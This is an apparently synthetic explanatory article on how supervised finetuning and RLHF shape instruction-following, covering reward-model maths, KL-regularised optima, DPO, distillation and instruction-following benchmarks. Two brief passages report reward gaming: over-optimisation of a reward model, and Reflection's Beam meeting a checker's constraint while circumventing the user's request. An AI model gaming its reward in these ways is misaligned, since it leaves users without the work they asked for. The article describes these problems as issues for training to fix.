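# How supervised finetuning and RLHF each shape instruction-following in language models

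## What are supervised finetuning and RLHF?

Supervised finetuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two methods of training a language model that continues text to follow instructions. Both start from a base model, which developers have only pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of mostly web text. In SFT, developers train the model to make example answers more probable. In RLHF, people judge which of several answers is better, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers use its scores to train the first. Developers normally run SFT before RLHF.

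A single prompt is enough to tell a base model from an assistant. Asked to name France's capital, a base model might continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because a list of questions is a plausible piece of text. A finetuned model answers that the capital is Paris. This example comes from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) also shows how two real models responded to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with an online gambling law, an international convention on plant varieties and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. The base model had learned the fact, but nothing in its training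 favoured stopping after stating it.

Following an instruction involves meeting both its stated requirements and the user's unstated intent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's finetuned version of its base model GPT-3. Paid labellers recorded separately whether an answer attempted the right task and whether it kept to explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. Users also leave much unstated. A user who wants a story about a frog may enter only two other frog stories as the prompt, and most users expect true answers without asking for them. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might turn to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, whereas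 InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. Unstated intent is the hardest part to measure because the labellers had to infer it from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the labellers' guess could differ from what the user meant.

### The three classic steps

The InstructGPT recipe is still the reference point for the field. It used about 40 contractors and three sets of prompts.

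In the first step, SFT, contractors wrote good answers to prompts (about 13,000 prompts in the training set), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the example answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that one. $D_{\text{demo}}$ is the set of examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. $\pi_\phi$ is the policy, which is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers, and $\phi$ is its parameters. A token to which the policy gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.9 adds only 0.11. This is the pretraining loss except that, as the RLHF Book describes, developers leave the prompt's tokens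 out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers and not to predict users' questions. They also wrap every message in special tokens that mark who is speaking. This format, called the chat template, gives the model fixed markers for the start and end of an answer.

The second step trains the reward model, which gives any prompt and answer a single score. It learns from preference data, which consists of pairs or rankings of answers to the same prompt, labelled by which is better. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers then removed the SFT model's last layer and trained the model to output one number instead of a distribution over tokens.

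To get from pairs to scores, the method borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the stronger answer wins more often, though not always. With $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the score that a reward model with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $y$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

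Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose one answer scores 3 and the other 2. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first answer about 73% of the time. Scores of −6 and −7 would give the same prediction. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

Training then makes the choices that labellers actually made as probable as possible:

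$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected and $D_{\text{pref}}$ the preference data. If the preferred answer leads by 1, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. A probabilistic model suits the data, because labellers disagree: those who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. But a single score leaves no room for the possibility that two labellers simply want different things.

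A trained reward model can be used without further training. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A developer can also run a reward-model audit, testing or inspecting which answers it scores highly before any policy learns from it.

The third step is the reinforcement learning proper. The policy, which starts as the SFT model, receives a prompt and samples an answer. The reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT this took 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Leaving aside one extra term, the objective is

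$$\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

$D$ is the set of prompts, and $y\sim\pi_\phi$ means that the answers come from the policy itself. This makes them on-policy data, unlike the contractor-written answers of the first step. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The average of the logarithm in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between policy and reference model, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from the reference model's and is zero when they are the same. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. An answer that the policy makes ten times as likely as the reference model does loses $2.3\beta$ points of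 reward.

Without that penalty, the policy could change in any way that raised the reward model's score. The reward model only approximates human judgement, having been fitted to a limited set of answers, and training can keep raising its score after true quality has stopped rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The extra term in InstructGPT's objective mixed in some ordinary pretraining text to protect abilities that the reinforcement learning had started to erode. Labellers preferred the largest resulting model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, a figure known as a win rate.

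Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons on the latest policy each time, but most of their own comparisons involved answers from SFT models.

### Two relatives of RLHF

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, uses the same kind of preference data and has the same objective, but it trains the policy directly, without a reward model. For each answer in a pair, DPO takes the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the reference model's, multiplies it by $\beta$, and uses the result in place of the reward model's score in the Bradley–Terry loss. This is much simpler to run, but it leaves no separate reward model that anyone could audit. DPO is not RLHF in the strict sense, because it uses neither a separately trained reward model nor reinforcement learning, and in its basic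 form the policy never samples an answer during training. Lambert observes that people now use "RLHF" loosely for several overlapping methods; the umbrella term for RLHF, DPO and other training on preference data is preference finetuning.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of human preferences to determine the reward. The program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running tests on code. This is not RLHF, because it involves no model of human preferences. It can train part of instruction-following, since a program can count paragraphs, but a program cannot judge whether an explanation would suit a six-year-old. The AI company Reflection encountered this limit with its model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection paired each written constraint with a Python function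 that tested for it, and found that training on the function alone led the model to satisfy the constraint while circumventing the user's actual request. Reflection therefore gave the reward only when a second model also judged that the answer had addressed the request.

### How recipes changed from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 there was essentially one pipeline, the three steps above. OpenAI used the same methods for ChatGPT, with small changes in data collection. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the pipeline used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining, and says it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had.

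By 2024 the best-documented open recipe was Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. It used SFT on about 1 million examples, most of them synthetic, then DPO on about 1 million preference pairs, and then a small reinforcement learning run with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, says RLHF plays a major role in it, which is true only if "RLHF" is used loosely.

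In 2025, training for reasoning models shifted its emphasis to verifiable rewards. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek began training DeepSeek-R1 with SFT on more than 100,000 worked reasoning samples, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It sampled from the resulting model, filtered the output into about 800,000 examples and ran SFT again. The last stage combined reward models of general preferences with further verifiable rewards. Even so, by Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining.

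In 2026 several laboratories stopped putting one model through every stage and instead trained a set of specialists and merged them. Lambert credits the first account of the modern version to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction-following, each trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning. A student model then learns from all of them by on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, the relevant specialist supplies the probability it would have given to each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven. Motif's developers switched off all other rewards during the merger, so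 whatever a specialist had learned from a reward model could reach the final model only through that specialist's probabilities. Merging specialists in this way makes it harder to trace a finished model's behaviour to one training method.

Not all laboratories work this way. Lambert calls them "far from unanimous". GLM-5, for example, goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation.

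Beam's recipe, from November 2026, is among the newest. Reflection trained two specialists, one for agentic work such as software engineering and one for "alignment", which covers safety, accuracy, instruction-following and helpfulness. Each went through a short SFT phase and then reinforcement learning, and Reflection merged the two by distillation. The reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs and produced over 100 million attempts at tasks. Most of the agentic rewards came from programs and rubrics. Human preferences were used to train the alignment specialist, in a component that Reflection likens to RLHF and to its variant with AI feedback. People rated answers on nine attributes, including separate ones for "constraint following" and "intent understanding", and also compared each answer with a fixed alternative. The reward model was a language model that read both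 answers and returned one of five verdicts. Reflection collected new human labels on 200 to 300 prompts every two weeks to keep the verdicts in line with human preferences as the policy changed.

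## How does each method change what a model is likely to say?

SFT and RLHF both work by changing the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers. They differ in who writes the answers used in training and in how much each answer counts. Both differences are visible in the gradients, the directions in which training moves a model's parameters. Leaving out the KL penalty, and roughly as *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets them out, training follows

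$$\text{SFT:}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{RL:}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the direction of change in the parameters $\phi$ that makes answer $y$ more probable. SFT updates the parameters in this direction for answers in a fixed dataset, all weighted equally, while reinforcement learning uses answers that the policy has just sampled and weights each by its reward.

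### SFT copies one token at a time

At each position in a demonstration, SFT's target gives probability 1 to the token the writer chose and 0 to every other token. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) show that each logit, the raw score a model converts into a probability, moves in proportion to the target minus the current probability. If the writer's token has a probability of 0.2, its logit rises by 0.8 times the step size, while the logit of another token at 0.5 falls by 0.5 times the step size.

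SFT lowers the probability of replies that differ from the demonstrations, whether or not they are good. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 2+2, for which "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct replies. If the demonstrations always use "four", SFT lowers the probability of "4" just as it lowers that of "5", and the loss doesn't mark "5" as wrong.

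Liang and colleagues compared SFT mathematically with training on an accurate reward for correctness, which is closer to verifiable rewards than to RLHF. Their model was a linear classifier that answers with one token. They split each update into a part that moves probability between right and wrong answers and a part that moves it among different wordings of the same answer. The first part has the same direction in both methods, but its size under reward training is the SFT size multiplied by the model's current chance of being right. A model that is right 1% of the time therefore shifts toward right answers a hundredth as much from a reward step as from a demonstration. The second part moves an SFT model toward the teacher's most frequent wording, whereas a reward-trained model that starts with no preference among correct wordings never develops one. This last result probably does not hold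 for RLHF, because a reward model trained on human preferences can score two correct wordings quite differently.

A token-by-token loss is also a weak way to teach properties of a whole answer. If a 200-token demonstration keeps to a two-paragraph limit, the decision to stop is one of those 200 tokens, and SFT gives it the same weight as any other.

### SFT trains on other writers' text

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's preceding tokens, even when it would have been very unlikely to write those tokens itself. In use, it continues from its own text. This mismatch is called exposure bias. If the model begins an answer badly, SFT has given it no practice in continuing from there.

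Lambert explains how errors can compound using a result from imitation learning, the study of machines that learn by copying experts. If a learner departs from the expert at a rate of at most $\epsilon$ per step, measured along paths the expert took, its total loss over $L$ steps can grow in proportion to $\epsilon L^2$. This is because one slip may lead to situations the learner wasn't trained on, and every later step then goes wrong. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and an answer of 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one slip is about 10%. If the model never recovers from a slip, about 48 of the 1,000 tokens will be bad on average. If it recovers at once, the average is 0.1.

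An algorithm called DAgger reduces the growth to $\epsilon L$. It lets the learner act, then asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reached. Lambert treats both results as analogies for language models, not guarantees, because they assume that each step either matches the expert or doesn't, while a language model outputs a distribution over tokens. Real models fall somewhere between the two extremes in the example, and the bound does not show where.

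On its training prompts, RLHF removes the mismatch between the text the model continues in training and the text it continues in use, because the model continues its own text in both. However, RLHF does not provide an expert's correction of that text, and the reward model's single score does not show which tokens raised or lowered it.

### RLHF can push an answer down

Suppose a policy can give only three answers when a user asks it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. Answer A is about gravity and relativity, B is a good account for adults, and C is one a child could follow. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3.

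The policy's average reward at the start is 0.40. In the update rule that Liang and colleagues use for reward training, each answer's logit moves in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That gives −0.28 for A, +0.15 for B and +0.13 for C. The KL penalty has no effect on this first step because the policy and reference model are still identical. SFT on demonstrations split evenly between B and C, treating each answer as one token, moves the logits by −0.70 for A, +0.25 for B and +0.45 for C. Although C has by far the highest reward, RLHF raises it much more slowly than SFT does because the policy seldom samples it.

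RLHF later changes B's probability in a way that SFT on these demonstrations cannot. As C becomes more common, the average reward rises. Once it passes B's reward of 1, the reward part of the update starts to lower B's probability. B is as good an answer as before, but RLHF compares it with the other answers the policy is giving at the time.

### The distribution that RLHF aims for

The KL penalty limits how far this process can go. For any reward and any $\beta$ above zero, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

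$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the new probability is proportional to the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation, which Lambert gives in full, consists of rewriting the objective for one prompt as

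$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \beta\log Z(x)\;-\;\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

At $\beta=1$, multiplying the three answers' reference probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^3$ gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 2.38, gives the fourth column below.

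| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | RLHF optimum, β = 1 | RLHF optimum, β = 0.5 | SFT optimum, half B and half C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (relativity) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0 |
| B (for adults) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| C (for a child) | 0.05 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

At $\beta=1$ the policy still gives answer A 29% of the time, although A has zero reward, because dropping it would increase the penalty more than the reward. A policy that always gave C would get a reward of 3 and a penalty of $\log 20$, also about 3, for a net score near zero. The optimal policy gets an average reward of 1.55 and a penalty of 0.68, for a net score of 0.87. Halving $\beta$ halves the penalty for concentrating on C.

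The SFT column contains neither the reference probabilities nor the rewards. A model fully trained with SFT reproduces the proportions in the demonstrations, so it would answer B half the time even if the demonstrators thought C was far better. In practice, developers stop training well before that point, so the starting model still affects what the finetuned model is likely to say.

Because reward models are based on the Bradley–Terry formula, the optimum can also be described in terms of human preferences. C's reward is 2 points higher than B's, which means people prefer C about 88% of the time, or by odds of 7.4 to 1. At $\beta=1$, RLHF multiplies the ratio of C's probability to B's by those odds. At $\beta=0.5$ it multiplies the ratio by the odds squared, about 55, and at $\beta=0.1$ by their tenth power. The policy can therefore end up giving the preferred response almost every time,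 even when one labeller in eight prefers the other.

DPO uses the same formula. Solving it for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and DPO uses the remaining difference in place of the difference between the reward model's scores.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents a collapse onto a few answers, because the optimum keeps some probability on every answer the reference model can give. This is mathematically right, but the guarantee is very weak, since at $\beta=0.1$ answer B keeps a probability of about one in a hundred million.

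GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same formula. Differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so with a low setting such as $\beta=0.001$ the target is effectively a single answer. They argue that this is one source of the loss of variety researchers have measured after reinforcement learning, and that even a training algorithm that works perfectly would produce it.

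They also point out that when two answers earn equal rewards, as often happens when a program marks answers right or wrong, their relative probability stays as it was in the reference model. If B and C both scored 1, B would remain five times as probable as C at every value of $\beta$. *SAGE* (2026), which concerns verifiable rewards, similarly argues that reasoning approaches that start out rare tend to stay rare, because the update multiplies reference probabilities.

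In practice, RLHF can directly reinforce only the answers that the policy samples. An answer with a probability of 0.05 will appear at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time, and a high reward can then make it more likely. An answer with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in those attempts, however highly the reward model would have scored it. SFT avoids this limit because its demonstrations supply the answer, which is a good reason to run it first.

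### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Researchers often summarise the contrast by writing that SFT covers and RL concentrates. The claim comes from the fact that KL divergence is not symmetric. With $P$ for a target distribution and $\pi$ for the policy, the two directions are

$$\text{forward: } \text{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{P(y)}$$

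SFT minimises the forward divergence from the distribution of demonstrations, because its loss equals that divergence plus a constant. RLHF minimises the reverse divergence to $\pi^*$, as the rewritten objective above shows.

Forward and reverse divergence penalize different errors. Suppose the target is the $\beta=1$ optimum, with probabilities of 0.29 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.42 for C, and the policy gives A and B 0.005 each and C the rest. The forward divergence is then 2.0 and the reverse divergence 0.81. If A and B fall to 0.0005 each, the forward divergence rises to 3.3, but the reverse divergence rises only to 0.86. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, states the general rule that the forward penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability for a target answer approaches zero, while the reverse penalty for an answer the policy never gives is zero.

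The opposite error reverses the ranking. If the target is an even split between B and C, but the policy still gives A 10% of the time and divides the rest equally between B and C, the forward divergence is only 0.11. The reverse divergence is infinite because the policy gives an answer that the target excludes. Forward KL therefore penalizes missing good answers heavily and leftover bad answers lightly, while reverse KL does the opposite.

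Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy matches the target, so if the policy can match it, minimizing either one leads to the same distribution. SFT therefore doesn't have to yield variety, nor does RLHF have to destroy it. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) explains that the classic contrast arises when the model is too simple to represent the whole target. If the target has two peaks and the model can form only one, the model will spread across both under forward KL and settle on one under reverse KL. Language models can represent distributions with many peaks. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) suggests that expressive models may weaken the contrast, although it expects the choice of direction to make some difference in practice.

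The target itself often matters more. At $\beta=0.5$ the target already puts 0.89 on C, and a policy fitted to it with forward KL would be just as concentrated. Similarly, SFT covers only the answers that demonstrators wrote, so if every demonstration were answer C, it would push the probability of C towards 1.

Replacing RLHF's reverse-KL penalty with a forward one does not necessarily spread out a model's answers either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the target as well as the divergence, and the new target can still be concentrated. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which is about verifiable rewards, proves that one strategy also takes over under a forward penalty when the gap in reward is large compared with $\beta$. For the three answers at $\beta=0.5$, its formula gives probabilities of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.82. This is a little less concentrated than before,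 but A is twice as likely as B even though A is the worst answer.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose fixing this by altering the rewards. They add reward to answers that are good but rare in the reference model, until all the good answers have equal probability in the target. If B and C both scored 1, C would need an extra $\beta\log 5$. In their experiments, this kept answers varied without lowering quality, with either direction of the penalty.

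### Methods between the two

SFT can use a model's own answers instead of human demonstrations. A developer can sample answers from the model, keep those that a reward model or a checking program rates highly, and run SFT on them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists several such methods, including STaR and ReST, and treats SFT in general as reinforcement learning without negative examples.

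On the three answers, filtered SFT behaves much like RL. If a program passes B and C and rejects A, the surviving samples are 83% B and 17% C, which is exactly the distribution that RL with a right-or-wrong reward approaches as $\beta$ falls to zero. If the developer instead draws 16 answers at a time and keeps the one with the highest reward, the kept answers are 0.3% A, 44% B and 56% C. With 64 draws, C's share is 96%. Drawing more answers has much the same effect as lowering $\beta$, and the reference probabilities again affect the result, as they do in RLHF.

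*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) goes further and argues that SFT on curated data is already a form of RL. If good answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the SFT objective is a lower bound on expected reward, so raising the objective raises the minimum expected reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal version, which depends on the inequality $u \geq 1+\log u$. Here $u$ is the policy's probability of giving an answer divided by the probability under the model that generated the data. The two sides are equal at $u=1$, but when the policy has made a good answer ten times as likely, $u$ is 10 and the bound is only 3.3. SFT is thus a close substitute for RL near the starting point and a poorer one as training moves away from it.

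The argument holds only if every answer in the data is good and the answers come from roughly the model's own distribution. Ordinary demonstrations often fail the second condition. Zhu and colleagues show what follows by treating SFT as if it were RL on the model's own samples. The implied reward for a demonstrated answer is then one divided by its current probability. A demonstration of C would have a weight of 20 and one of B a weight of 4, only because the model is less likely to produce C.

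The harm from that extra weight seems to depend on why the answer was surprising. Dynamic fine-tuning, a variant of SFT, cancels the extra weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. Zhu and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples in each of two fields. In mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B, the variant gained 15.2 points over the base model, while plain SFT gained 4.1. On medical questions, with Llama-2-7B, the variant lost 2.2 points, while plain SFT gained 2.0. The researchers attribute the drop to drift away from the base model. When they added a KL penalty to limit this drift, the variant gained 10.7 points on the medical questions. Xie and colleagues offer another explanation, that a low probability can mean either a poor example or a fact the model has yet to learn, and the variant gives less weight to both. Because the experiment used a different model for each field,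 it cannot separate these explanations. It also did not test open-ended instructions.

RL can also resemble SFT when the reward depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong. According to work cited in *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025), several popular RL algorithms then amount to maximizing some increasing function of the probability that the model answers correctly. The difference is that RL counts every correct answer the model can produce, while SFT counts only those in its dataset.

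Filtered SFT still differs from full RL in two ways. First, full RL keeps drawing fresh samples, while a filtered dataset starts to go out of date as soon as the policy changes, unless the developer samples again. Training on answers that are likely under the current policy helps to explain why on-policy methods tend to find solutions close to the starting model, a tendency known as RL's Razor. Second, full RL also uses bad answers, while filtered SFT discards them and so gets no direct signal against a particular mistake. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points to an advantage of discarding them: an objective with only positive examples has an upper limit, and training is stable, whereas pushing down the log-probability of a fixed set of bad answers has no natural stopping point and can wreck the model.

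*Agent Q* (2024) reported that filtered SFT tended to perform worse than standard RL in text generation, particularly in reasoning. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy et al. (2026) propose that one reason a separate judge helps is that learning to recognise a good answer can be easier than learning to write one.

On-policy distillation, which several laboratories now use to merge specialist models, combines features of RLHF and SFT. As in RLHF, the student model writes the answers, which largely removes exposure bias. As in SFT, every token gets its own feedback. According to Lambert, the usual signal for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.3. If the student gives it 0.45 and the teacher 0.9, the signal is +0.69. Training can therefore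 lower the probability of a specific token in a specific answer more directly than a demonstration or a single score for the whole answer can.

The distillation objective is a reverse KL divergence to the teacher. The rewritten RLHF objective has the same form, so RLHF is mathematically a distillation from a hypothetical teacher, $\pi^*$, whose token probabilities nobody can look up. In actual distillation, the teacher's token probabilities are available, but the student learns the teacher's faults as well as its skills.

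The teacher can be the model itself rather than a stronger one. Lambert describes how the software company Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5 partly by self-distillation. A judge read the model's attempts and inserted a hint where it found a common bug. Training then moved the probabilities the model produced without the hint towards those it had produced with the hint.

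## How is instruction-following measured, and what makes a comparison fair?

Researchers measure instruction-following by testing the finished model. A person or a language model compares its answers with another model's, or a program checks whether its answers meet stated constraints. Researchers need these tests because neither a low SFT loss nor a high reward shows how well a model follows instructions.

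### Human and model judges

Human evaluations usually report a win rate. People can consider unstated intent, but the work is slow and expensive. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* that the results depend on which annotators were used, so other teams may not be able to reproduce them.

A win rate also depends on the opponent. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 does not mean that it followed 85% of instructions, because an answer that fails to follow the instruction can still win if the other answer is worse. Small differences are often noise. Over 500 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

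Language-model judges are much cheaper than human raters. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 a prompt, a model's answer and a reference answer, and counted how often it chose the model's. They also checked that GPT-4's choices were a good proxy for human preferences. With fixed reference answers, researchers can put many models on one scale without comparing every pair.

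Language-model judges have consistent biases, which do not average out over more comparisons as random disagreement does. They tend to favour long answers, even when the extra text adds nothing. Human labellers often share this bias, so a policy trained with a reward model based on their choices can learn to write longer answers, which the judge then rates more highly.

AlpacaEval, an automatic test with prompts from several open instruction and dialogue datasets, corrects for this with a length-controlled win rate. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices between a model $m$ and a baseline $b$. In simplified form, for a prompt $x$,

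$$P(m \succ b \mid x)=\sigma\big(a + c\,\ell(x) + d(x)\big)$$

where $a$ is the model's general advantage, $\ell(x)$ measures how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, $c$ is the weight the judge appears to give to length, and $d(x)$ adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. Suppose a model wins 65% of the time, which corresponds to a total of 0.62 inside the brackets, and length accounts for 0.40 of it. The remaining 0.22 gives a win rate of 55%.

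This correction may count part of a real improvement as length bias, for example when a user needs three more steps of an explanation and the RLHF model supplies them. The regression also doesn't correct for other biases, such as a preference for bulleted lists or for whichever answer comes first. Evaluators can address the order bias by showing each pair in both orders.

Judge models still make errors when asked narrower questions. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 4 31B to check answers against specific criteria, and the model's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.73 against human annotations. F1 combines the share of positive verdicts that were correct with the share of actual positives that the judge found. A perfect judge would score 1.

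### Constraints that a program can check

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval to measure instruction-following without a judge. Each of its 541 prompts contains one to three constraints of 25 types, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a required closing phrase, and a short program checks each constraint. Strict scoring checks the answer as written. Loose scoring also checks versions with the first line, the last line or the asterisks that mark bold text removed, in every combination, and passes the answer if any version passes. Loose scoring can therefore pass a correct answer that strict scoring would fail for opening with "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass an answer that exceeded its word limit.

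Researchers can count success by constraint or by prompt. Suppose two prompts have three constraints each, and a model meets all three in the first and two in the second. It has met five of six constraints (83%) but fully satisfied only one of two prompts (50%). In 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% by constraint and 76.9% by prompt on IFEval under strict scoring. The gap was smaller than in the example partly because many IFEval prompts have fewer than three constraints.

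Confusing scores counted by prompt with scores counted by constraint can introduce an error larger than the effect being studied. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.7% by prompt and 70.7% by constraint. SFT raised its prompt score by one point. Comparing the original model's prompt score with the finetuned model's constraint score would show a gain of more than ten points.

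IFEval is now saturated. The top score in LLM Reference's *IFEval*, a table of published results, was 96.8 in late November 2026, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scored 96.7. Only one of the five highest entries specifies whether its score is the share of prompts or of constraints satisfied.

Some of that success comes from practice on IFEval's own constraint types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test for this. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, scored below 50%. By November 2026, the highest score was 83.3%, for Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*.

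Whether IFBench is saturated depends on what "saturated" means. In May 2026 Ai2 (2026), the institute that created it, reported that it was not saturated and that scores did not follow general capability: Grok 4.20 scored 82.9%, GPT-5.5 75.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 less than 59%. A month later Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from the composite index it uses to rank models, because the benchmark no longer separated frontier models well enough. The best score has barely moved since May, so scores seem to have levelled off before models solved the test.

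IFBench remains useful for small models, which researchers often use to compare training methods. *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge*, a developer's announcement from August 2026, reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B scored 87.9 on IFEval but 39.2 on IFBench.

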